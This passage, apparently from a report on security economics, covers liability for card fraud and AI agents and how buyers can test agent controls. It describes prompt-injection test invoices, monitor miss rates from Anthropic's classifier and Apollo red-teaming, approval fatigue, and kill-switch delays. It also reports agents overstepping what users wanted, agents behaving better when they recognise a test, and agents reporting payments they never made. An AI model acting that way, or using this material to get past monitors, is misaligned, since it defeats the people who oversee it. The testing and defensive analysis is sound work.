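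The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks, and the early papers rely on court cases and interviews rather than matched fraud statistics. The explanation also came years after the observation. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls that the US banks' lower spending still puzzled him in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard. Lower spending was also not always wise. Anderson's first paper treated the missing modules as a weakness and suggested that some banks found them too expensive or too hard to install.

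Dishonest customers cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year, even though US banks have to pay for failures. British bankers had predicted a great many false claims, which is a common objection to making institutions pay.

### A deadline for chip cards

A chip on a payment card generates a new code for each purchase, so it is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe. In the United States, the bank that issued a card used to bear the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. In 2011 and 2012, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard announced that from October 1, 2015, the merchant would pay if the bank had issued a chip card and the merchant had no terminal to read it. The bank would still pay if both had adopted chips or neither had. Petrol stations had until 2020 to adopt chip terminals.

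Suppose a shop takes $4,000 a year in counterfeit payments, and a chip terminal costs $1,500. Under the old rule, the bank bore that loss, so the terminal would have saved the shop nothing. Now that the new rule makes the shop bear it, the terminal would pay for itself in less than five months.

Merchants responded quickly. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 places that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019. According to the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, people used the chip for less than 5 percent of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments in 2015 and nearly 90 percent in 2022.

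The fraud figures are harder to interpret. Those in the table come from Visa itself, from a survey of card networks in the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018), and from Kansas City Fed calculations based largely on what banks reported.

| Measure | Before | After | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip terminals | Third quarter of 2015 | Down 87% by early 2019 | Visa |
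| Counterfeit fraud at all merchants | Third quarter of 2015 | Down 62% by early 2019 | Visa |
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion in 2015 | $2.91 billion in 2016 | Federal Reserve |
| Online and other remote card fraud | $3.40 billion in 2015 | $4.57 billion in 2016 | Federal Reserve |
| Counterfeit debit fraud per $10,000 spent in person, Visa-type networks | $9.00 in 2015 | $9.10 in 2021 | Kansas City Fed |
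| The same, networks that traditionally use PINs | $3.20 in 2015 | $1.70 in 2021 | Kansas City Fed |

Visa's 62 percent figure is a better guide than its 87 percent figure, because criminals could use counterfeit cards at shops that had not upgraded. But Visa had promoted the change, and its comparison ends in 2019. The Kansas City Fed found that counterfeit debit fraud on Visa-type networks fell to $6.60 per $10,000 in 2017 and then rose back to its starting level. Both sets of figures can be right, since Visa also counted credit cards and measured dollars rather than rates. The Kansas City Fed also had to estimate what share of the banks' transactions took place in shops rather than remotely.

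One likely reason for the rebound is that criminals copied magnetic stripes onto cards with deliberately damaged chips, so terminals fell back to reading the stripe. The bank generally paid for this fraud, so a merchant that had installed a chip terminal had already done everything the new rule rewarded. The rule gave merchants a reason to buy terminals but not to ask for PINs, and fraud with lost or stolen debit cards almost tripled on the same networks, where customers usually didn't need a PIN.

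Some fraud probably also moved online, where a chip doesn't help. Remote fraud rose by about a third in the first full year, more than in-person fraud fell. But people were also buying more online. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that debit fraud as a share of remote spending rose gradually over the decade, without the surge that many other countries saw after introducing chips. Hayashi suggests that US criminals had less reason to move online because in-person fraud was still fairly easy, and that US companies already had better defences online.

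The effect of liability is also hard to separate from the effect of the chip. Banks issued hundreds of millions of chip cards over the same years, and a chip payment needs both a card and a terminal. Countries whose governments led the change reached even higher chip use. Still, the timing supports the view that shifting liability persuaded American merchants to buy terminals. They had known about the deadline for years, but few payments used chips before it.

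Some of the loss fell on cardholders, who could do little to prevent it. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* shows that they bore less than 2 percent of debit fraud losses at large banks in 2011 and almost 22 percent in 2023. They bore about 31 percent of losses from counterfeit cards in 2023. Hayashi found no change in the consumer protection rules up to 2021 that would explain the rise. Banks may have become stricter about refunds, or customers may have become slower to report fraud.

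The chip rule suggests that a vendor of AI agents will install whatever releases it from liability. It will install a prompt injection filter if having one is enough, but it also has a reason to update the filter as attacks change if it must pay for each fraudulent payment that gets through.

### Promises that depend on the customer's settings

A vendor can also accept liability voluntarily through an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's loss. Microsoft promises to defend business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI services, and to "pay for any adverse judgments". Customers who build their own products on its Azure OpenAI Service qualify only if they use the safeguards Microsoft requires.

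Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists two mitigations that apply generally, except to GitHub products. First, the customer's product must include a metaprompt (a standing instruction to the model) telling the model not to infringe copyright. Microsoft has required this since December 1, 2023, and supplies a sample. Second, the customer must have evaluated the product and have a report of the evaluation.

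The metaprompt takes almost no effort to add, but a model may not always follow it. The evaluation could do more if the customer fixes the product after a bad result. Filing the report without acting on it would satisfy a lawyer but wouldn't change what the model produces.

Microsoft pays when the safeguards fail, so it has a reason to require ones that work. Suppose a vendor gives such a promise to 1,000 customers, and each has a 1 percent yearly chance of a claim that costs $500,000. The vendor would expect to pay $5 million a year. A safeguard that prevents 40 percent of claims would save it $2 million a year, but without the promise the whole saving would go to customers.

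The conditions can also work against customers. If 300 of the 1,000 forget to keep their evaluation up to date and lose their cover, the vendor's expected bill falls by $1.5 million, but no fewer people suffer harm. A vendor can therefore save money by building good safeguards or, more cheaply, by setting complicated conditions. It would help if the vendor turned the safeguards on by default and warned customers before their cover lapsed.

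Card payments have a similar arrangement. US merchants generally bear the loss from online fraud, but the bank bears it if the merchant uses 3D Secure, an extra identity check such as a one-time password. Hayashi notes that US merchants have adopted it less widely than merchants in Europe and Australia. Perhaps they expect to lose more from abandoned purchases than they would save on fraud, in which case free cover isn't enough to make them accept an inconvenient safeguard.

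Calder's vendor might make a promise like this by agreeing to repay any payment the agent sends to an unknown account, as long as Calder keeps both the check against accounts on file and human approval above $5,000 turned on. Calder would then have a financial reason to leave both on, and the account check would stop the fake invoice.

The same promise would give Calder a reason to stay. If it is worth $5,000 a year, a rival without such a promise must be cheaper or better by that amount to win Calder over. The promise is a benefit, like a better filter, and a rival could match it. The lock-in is more harmful if the conditions require the vendor's own filter, because Calder could lose its cover by switching to a better one from an independent company. If the conditions instead require a test score, such as blocking 95 percent of a standard set of attacks, Calder could use any filter that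 meets it. Calder should also check whether claims about the agent's past work stay covered after Calder leaves the vendor.

### Caps, exclusions and the approval button

Other terms in a contract can remove much of an indemnity's protection. A liability cap limits how much the vendor will pay, and an exclusion means it pays nothing for some kinds of loss. Suppose Calder's contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $72,000. The table compares two invented failures that the vendor could prevent.

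| Failure | Yearly chance | Calder's loss | Value of prevention to Calder | Value to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a fake invoice | 2% | $48,000 | $960 | $960 |
| The agent empties the main account | 0.1% | $2,000,000 | $2,000 | $72 |

If the vendor has 1,000 customers like Calder and each repair costs $500,000, the first repair saves the vendor $960,000 and is worth making. The second would save customers $2 million but the vendor only $72,000, so the vendor wouldn't make it. The cap therefore encourages the vendor to fix small, frequent failures. An exclusion for payments that a third party obtained by fraud would remove the reason to make the first repair too.

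Vendors can also avoid liability by how they organise the work. In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson described software companies that charged a substantial fee to install upgrades. Most customers installed the upgrades themselves and lost much of their ability to sue if doing so damaged their files. Companies that wrote custom software had clients sign off every small change, partly to make a lawsuit harder.

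Human approval of an agent's actions could serve the same purpose. If Calder's clerk approves the fake invoice after sixty others that morning, the vendor can say that a person authorised the payment. A vendor that bears no loss after approval has little reason to make the screen clearer, and some reason to request more approvals than a clerk can review properly. If the contract made the vendor share the loss whenever its screen failed to show that the bank account was new, the vendor would gain from showing it.

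As banks moved services online, Gladman and co-authors warned in a 2000 article that some banks' terms could make customers liable for transactions they had not authorised. They argued that customers could not protect themselves from this risk with the technology available to them or the precautions an ordinary person could take.

### Why insurers prefer failures that happen separately

An insurer that pays for agents' mistakes has a financial reason to check that controls work. Suppose it charges Calder $3,000 a year, or $1,800 if the account check passes a test. If the check costs $1,000 a year to run, the $1,200 discount more than covers it. But if the insurer only asks Calder to tick a box on a form, Calder can get the discount without a working check. The insurance that came with ElevenLabs' voice agent was more promising because insurers could look at the results of simulated attacks.

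Insurance works best when failures are unrelated. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100,000 claim, can expect an average of ten claims a year, or $1 million. If the failures are independent, it will almost never see 30 claims in a year. But if all the customers rely on the same filter, and any attack that gets past it works against all of them, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. It must then hold far more money in reserve and charge for doing so, or refuse the risk.

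Anderson and Moore gave this as one reason why insurance against cyberattacks was slow to develop. They doubted that even Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made software vendors responsible for failures. Their article is old, and the market has grown since, but the problem is hard to avoid when most customers depend on a few vendors. An insurer that covers Calder for mistakes by a popular agent may therefore care less about Calder's own settings than about how many of the insurer's other customers use the same agent.

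Laws can also create the losses that people insure against. Anderson noted in 2012 that insurers became more interested once companies had to notify the people whose data they had lost. Writing to five million customers is expensive, so companies now had to pay for breaches they might once have kept quiet. A similar duty to report agents' failures might give insurers the claims data they need to price different controls.

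### Duties on paper and liability for harm

The European Union uses both kinds of rule. Its AI Act sets requirements for how providers build and document certain systems, and its product liability rules make producers pay for some of the harm that defective products cause.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must record events automatically and allow people to supervise and stop it. Calder's purchasing agent probably falls outside this category. Burnat and Davidson point out that the Act lets providers of some high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and that more paperwork under a provider's control is not independent checking. They see more promise in the Act's requirement to report serious incidents, if the reports are complete and a regulator acts on them.

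The revised Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that it caused the harm, and that the directive covers that kind of damage, but not that the producer was careless. The directive compensates individuals, mainly for injury and for damage to private property or data, so Calder could not use it to recover $48,000 of company money. One advantage over most contracts is that a producer cannot use contract terms to exclude this liability towards an injured person.

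A third law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence and presume some facts in a victim's favour unless the defendant disproved them. Victims would still have had to show fault. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

| Rule | Could good paperwork satisfy it? | Does the vendor pay more when harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|
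| AI Act documentation and risk management | Largely, if nobody independent checks | Not directly |
| AI Act logging and human oversight | Partly, since the functions must exist but may work poorly | Not directly |
| AI Act incident reporting | No, because an incident triggers the duty | Only if a report leads to a penalty |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | No | Yes, for covered damage that a victim can prove |
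| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | No | It would have made fault-based claims easier |

The duties in the first two rows still matter. A victim needs a log to prove what an agent did, so requiring vendors to keep one can make a liability claim possible. Liability then gives the vendor a reason to prevent harm, not just record it. Burnat and Davidson's model supports combining logging rules with liability. In the model, liability tied directly to harm leads the vendor to prevent more of it, even if the vendor controls the logs, but gives the vendor no reason to make those logs more open.

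### Who can prove what went wrong?

Liability does little to deter vendors if a lawsuit would cost victims more than they can expect to recover. Suppose Calder has a 70 percent chance of proving that the filter was defective and, if it does, a 60 percent chance of proving that the defect caused the loss. Its expected recovery is 0.7 × 0.6 × $48,000, or about $20,000. If the lawsuit would cost $25,000, Calder won't bring it, and the vendor can ignore the risk. The odds are worse when the model, the platform and the console come from three companies, each of which can blame the others.

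The British cash machine disputes show that access to evidence can decide a case. In one, a woman was charged with stealing from a colleague's account, and the bank said that nobody could have withdrawn the money without the colleague's card and PIN. The defence asked for the bank's security manuals and audit reports, the bank refused, and the court acquitted her. Anderson reported that banks usually stopped cooperating once a court granted such requests, and that the case then collapsed. Scotland Yard worried that guilty people could escape the same way. For a company in Calder's position, a contract that made the vendor either hand over its records within 30 days of a loss or bear that loss might be worth more than a generous indemnity, because without the records the company might never be able to prove it was owed anything.

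Moving the burden of proof to vendors would also make them pay for some losses that their customers caused, such as when a clerk shares a password, and they would raise prices to cover those losses. Anderson and Moore cite the principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. With an agent, one party can rarely manage the risk alone, because the vendor maintains the filter and Calder decides whether the bank account check is on. The chip-card rule dealt with a similar split by charging whichever side had failed to upgrade. An agent contract could do the same with a list of safeguards that both sides revise each year to keep up with new attacks.

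Heavy liability could also drive small vendors out of the market, making it harder for the remaining vendors' customers to switch. A vendor with 30 customers like Calder earns about $2.2 million a year, so a single $2 million claim could put it out of business, while a vendor with 50,000 such customers could easily pay it. Small vendors might also be unable to buy insurance. A vendor with few assets may take the risk anyway, since it can't lose more than it owns.

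A higher cap would be a compromise. At ten times the yearly fee, Calder's vendor would pay up to $720,000 for an emptied account. Preventing that failure would then be worth $720 a year per customer to the vendor, or $720,000 across 1,000 customers. That would justify the $500,000 repair it skipped under the lower cap. The small vendor could lose a third of a year's revenue on one claim, but it might survive.

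## How can a buyer test whether a control works?

A contract that makes the vendor pay for failures helps only if the customer can show that a control failed. A SOC 2 report won't show this, because the auditor doesn't attack the filter. Buyers can learn a lot by running six checks themselves, most of which need little help from the vendor. The examples use invented figures for Harrow Freight, a fictional transport company with 400 agents.

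### 1. Count the agents

Harrow's console lists 240 agents. To find out how many it misses, Harrow needs a second count from sources outside the console, such as sign-in records, network traffic and expense claims for AI subscriptions.

Vendors' discovery tools can help, but each covers only certain places. Okta, which sells identity software, finds unregistered agents by monitoring managed Chrome browsers for employees who give an outside tool access to company accounts. This method would miss an agent that runs on a server with a stored password. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that agents from earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Foundry may appear as ordinary applications, so a count of agent identities would miss them.

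Suppose Harrow's second count finds 300 agents, and the console lists 180 of them, or 60 percent. If the console lists the same share of all agents, its 240 entries imply a total of 240/0.6, or 400. The two lists together name 360 agents, so about 40 are on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the two lists miss agents independently. If employees hide some agents on purpose, both lists will tend to miss them, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

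Harrow should also count actions. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1 percent of OpenAI's internal coding-agent traffic was outside the company's monitoring, mainly in custom or local setups. It is useful to ask a vendor for a similar figure, although a rarely used agent may matter more than its share of traffic if it has access to the bank account.

### 2. Find out which controls block

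Harrow needs to know what happens when each registered agent breaks a rule. Microsoft recommends starting the policies that block agents in report-only mode. Like the recording mode of Amazon's gateway, this mode blocks nothing until someone turns on enforcement. *Control 2.25*, an independent guide to Agent 365 for financial firms, advises customers to check which policies are included after each major Microsoft release, before claiming that any are in force.

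Harrow finds that 120 of its 240 registered agents are in blocking mode. If the control catches 90 percent of violations by those agents, and violations are spread evenly across all 400, the share it stops is

240/400 × 120/240 × 0.90 = 0.27

or 27 percent. The same calculation shows which improvement would help most.

| Situation | Agents in blocking mode | Share caught there | Share of all violations stopped |
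|---|---|---|---|
| As Harrow found it | 120 | 90% | 27% |
| A perfect filter | 120 | 100% | 30% |
| Blocking for every registered agent | 240 | 90% | 54% |
| Every agent registered and in blocking mode | 400 | 90% | 90% |

Harrow would gain little from a more accurate filter until it changes the settings it already has.

Violations are probably not spread evenly across agents. If unregistered agents break rules three times as often as the others, the control stops only 15 percent of violations. If Harrow turned on blocking for its riskiest agents first, and those agents break rules three times as often as the rest, the control stops about 51 percent.

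### 3. Plant violations and time the response

A planted violation is a harmless event that the control should stop. Harrow could send its payment agent an invoice containing hidden instructions and the number of a bank account that Harrow owns. It could also ask an agent to email a file of invented salaries to an outside address that Harrow controls. For each test, Harrow records whether the control blocked the action, when the first alert arrived and when a person responded. Harrow should tell the bank and the legal department about the tests in advance, but it should not tell the staff who watch the alerts when the tests will happen. It should run some of them at weekends.

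Harrow also needs harmless cases that look suspicious, such as a real supplier that has changed banks, because a filter that blocks everything would catch every violation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed violations. In auto mode, a second AI model decides whether to block the riskier actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of real dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent, so a vendor that advertises only one of these rates is giving buyers an incomplete result.

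Suppose Harrow's control catches all 60 planted violations. It could still miss some real ones. If it missed 5 percent of violations at random, it would have a slightly less than 1 in 20 chance of catching all 60 (0.95⁶⁰), and a higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but not lower ones.

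The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* tests with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from setting the chance of a perfect score, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equal to 0.05, where *p* is the miss rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *n* × *p* is about 3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 4.9 percent for 60 tests.

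*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. Harrow would need 300 tests without a miss to lower the limit to 1 percent. A single miss in 60 tests would raise it to almost 8 percent.

If the control instead caught 54 of the 60, or 90 percent, the true rate could plausibly be from 80 to 96 percent. Harrow's overall estimate of 27 percent would then have a range of about 24 to 29 percent. This calculation assumes the tests are independent, so Harrow should vary them, because sixty copies of one invoice provide little more information than a single copy.

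### Why planted tests can flatter a control

A control may perform better on artificial tests than on the mistakes agents make in real work. Anthropic's full check missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic called the second figure "the honest number". The sample is small and the two sets contain different kinds of action, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much artificial tests overstate a control's performance. In most of the real misses, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" had asked for a tidier code change but had not agreed to overwrite its history. Artificial tests tend to lack this kind of ambiguity because the people who write them usually make the violation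 clear.

Vendors can also prepare for tests they have seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check, showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept a separate set secret. After Anthropic made repairs, the check caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is good evidence that the repairs worked beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen. If Harrow gave its vendor all 60 examples, it could not tell next year whether the filter had improved or the vendor had just blocked those 60. Harrow could instead share 30 and keep the rest for the next round.

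A buyer can only plant failures that someone has already imagined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Deliberate attackers are another problem, because one who finds a gap will keep using it instead of trying a representative sample of methods. An agent that recognises a test might also behave better than usual.

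Planted tests can also be harder than daily work. Across both sets of Apollo's attacks, the check's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, but Anthropic warned against treating 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo had designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Harrow should therefore trust the scores more for comparing years and products than for predicting losses.

### 4. Compare the vendor's log with a separate record

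Harrow takes 300 agent payments from its bank statement and looks for each one in the console's log. If it finds 291, the log is missing 3 percent of them. Nine missing payments from a single night suggest an outage, while nine from one agent suggest that the agent never sent its records. Harrow should also check logged payments against the bank statement, because an agent may have reported a payment it never made.

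Planted violations are useful here too, because Harrow knows exactly what happened and when. A customer who had checked Microsoft's Copilot log this way might have found the missing file names before a researcher did.

Some entries may be present under an unexpected name. When someone creates an agent identity in Microsoft's system, the audit log records the event as adding a "service principal", the general term for an application's account. Microsoft says a separate field shows whether an agent was involved. Harrow should check for such labels before accusing the vendor of losing records.

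*Control 2.25* recommends sending approval records and copies of the agent list to the company's own log system. The company then keeps these records if the vendor deletes its copy or the contract ends. But a copy of the vendor's log can't replace the comparison with the bank statement.

### 5. Try the rules and logs in another tool

An "export" button may produce only a list of agents. *Control 2.25* says the list should include details such as each agent's owner, status and latest approval, and suggests other ways to get any that are missing from Microsoft's file. Even a complete list doesn't include the rules for what the agents may do.

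Harrow can test this with a trial version of a rival product. It rebuilds ten rules, some simple and some complicated, in the new tool and repeats the planted violations. It then loads a month of logs and asks someone to trace one payment from the original email to the bank. An open log format makes this easier, but a trial will show whether the transferred logs still contain the details an investigator needs.

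The trial also gives a better estimate of the switching cost. If ten of Calder's 140 rules took 12 hours to rebuild and test, all of them would take about 168 hours, or $12,600 at $75 an hour. That is about half of the $25,000 Calder allowed for rewriting its policies, filters and alerts, but it doesn't include the filters and alerts.

The same test applies to vendors that market their products as protection against lock-in. Okta (2026), for example, promoted its links to many agent platforms this way. These links may well make it easier to change platforms, but the customer would then depend on Okta's directory and should also find out how to leave it.

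### 6. Stop an agent and time it

In the same announcement, Okta promised that customers could "instantly revoke all access tokens", the temporary passes that let an agent into other systems. An Okta support article describes a longer process, in which an administrator must separately disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that issues its tokens. This stops the agent from getting new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. Nothing triggers these steps automatically. The two descriptions may be compatible, but an administrator who learned during an emergency that existing tokens must be revoked separately would lose time.

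Microsoft's controls can have a similar delay. Access tokens normally last 60 or 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Microsoft can end access much sooner after certain events, such as an administrator disabling an account, but only for applications whose tokens support this. Microsoft rechecks its access policies when an agent asks for a new token, so a new rule may not take effect until then. The effect of a block also depends on where the administrator applies it. In the Microsoft 365 admin center, blocking an agent built in Foundry or SharePoint affects only its availability in Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft's instructions.

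To measure the delay, Harrow could give a test agent a task that writes the time to a file every ten seconds. An administrator stops the agent mid-task and notes the time. The last line in the file shows when the agent actually stopped. Harrow should repeat this on each platform and check that the agent can't restart. Harrow should begin with one agent at a quiet hour, because Microsoft warns that disabling agent identities can make other functions fail.

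OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a much faster system for its own research models. It halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and OpenAI designed it to stop the models if the system itself goes down. Buyers can compare a vendor's claim with the 35-second figure, although Harrow can't buy this system and controls far less of the equipment its models run on than OpenAI does.

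Staff also need time to decide whether to stop an agent. OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff can't confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Suppose one of Harrow's agents makes a bad payment every two minutes. If the alert takes 10 minutes, the decision takes 30 and the last token takes another 60 to expire, the agent can make about 50 bad payments. With a 35-second stop, it can make about 20, and most of the remaining delay comes from the decision. Pausing the agent while staff investigate would then help more than a faster off switch.

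### Does anyone read the request before approving it?

Human approval needs a separate test because it depends on the attention of the person who clicks. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, and had earlier reported 93 percent.

To find out whether reviewers are reading the requests they approve, the company has to plant some that any informed reviewer should refuse. A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped reading, since most requests are harmless. Suppose 3 percent of requests deserve refusal. A careful reviewer who refuses exactly those and a reviewer who refuses 3 percent at random will both approve 97 percent, but the second will stop only about 3 percent of the bad requests.

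Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at approval prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that fatigue plays a part. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have blocked just under 90 percent.

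The testers were not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour automatic approval, since it reports that teams with automatic approval finish about 25 percent more code changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

At Harrow, the safety team could plant 40 bad requests among thousands of ordinary ones over three months, and ensure that approving one has no effect. If clerks refuse 80 percent of the planted requests and 3 percent of the rest, they are probably reading the requests. If they refuse only 5 percent of the planted requests, they are mostly approving out of habit. Each planted request should contain a warning sign the clerk can see. If the warning sign is a new bank account, for example, but the screen doesn't show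 that the account is new, a wrong approval reveals a fault in the screen rather than in the clerk.

Harrow should tell staff that such tests take place and use the results to change the work, not to punish anyone. Otherwise clerks may refuse anything unusual to protect themselves. Harrow could, for example, ask clerks to make fewer decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some plans are surely rejected over taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people think harder about a whole plan than about one request in a long series.

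Human approval also covers only some sessions, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and ordinary users caught them as often as the paid testers did, human approval would stop only about 10 percent of those commands.

### Terms to settle before signing

A customer may lose the benefit of these tests if the contract forbids them or the vendor later withdraws the evidence. Some software licences don't allow customers to publish test results. The wording in the table is a suggestion, and a large buyer could ask for more.

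| Term | What the contract could require | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Right to test and publish | The customer may plant harmless violations without warning, and may publish results after giving the vendor 30 days to make repairs | Only the vendor's own results reach other buyers |
| Log export | The vendor delivers complete logs every day, in a documented format and at no extra charge, to storage the customer controls | The evidence disappears when a subscription or storage period ends |
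| Notice of control failures | The vendor reports any failure of a control or log within 72 hours of learning of it, with the dates affected, even if the repair is automatic | The customer treats an incomplete log as proof |
| Help with leaving | The vendor exports rules and identities, keeps the old console readable for six months and provides staff at a fixed hourly rate | The customer knows the control is weak but can't afford to replace it |

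Breaking these promises needs to have a consequence, so the contract could cut the fee by 20 percent while a control fails an agreed test, and let the customer leave without a penalty if it fails again after 60 days. The 30-day wait before publication protects other customers from attackers who read the results.

Harrow has the most bargaining power before it moves its agents onto the platform. A company of Calder's size probably can't get a large vendor to change its standard contract at any stage. It could buy through a trade association that negotiates for many members, or favor a vendor whose standard terms allow testing and export.

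### When one bundled product is enough

If the full procedure takes Harrow 150 hours at $75 an hour, it costs $11,250, or about $28 per agent. Calder has only ten agents, but it would still have to learn the method, set up test accounts and try out a second tool. If that took 40 hours at the same rate, it would cost $3,000, or $300 per agent.

Adding an independent oversight product costs much more than testing the existing one. Suppose such a product costs Calder $12,000 a year and takes five hours a week of an administrator's time, worth another $19,500, for a total of $31,500 a year. If it raises the share of attempted fraud that Calder stops from 60 to 75 percent, it pays for itself only when criminals attempt to steal more than $210,000 a year. If Calder expects attempts worth $60,000, the product would save only $9,000.

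In that position, a single bundled product is the better choice. One administrator can keep one set of permissions correct more reliably than two sets, and there is only one list of alerts to read. Calder should still keep the check on supplier bank accounts in its payment system, where a fault in the bundle can't switch it off, and store its own copy of the log.

Calder could run a short version of the tests in about two days by planting ten invoices, comparing one month's log with the bank statement and timing one stop. Ten tests are too few for the rule of three, but by the exact formula, a control that catches all ten could still have a miss rate of up to 26 percent. If Calder plants ten different invoices every quarter and the control catches all 40, the upper limit on the miss rate falls to about 7.5 percent by the end of the year, provided the vendor hasn't changed the filter during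 that time.
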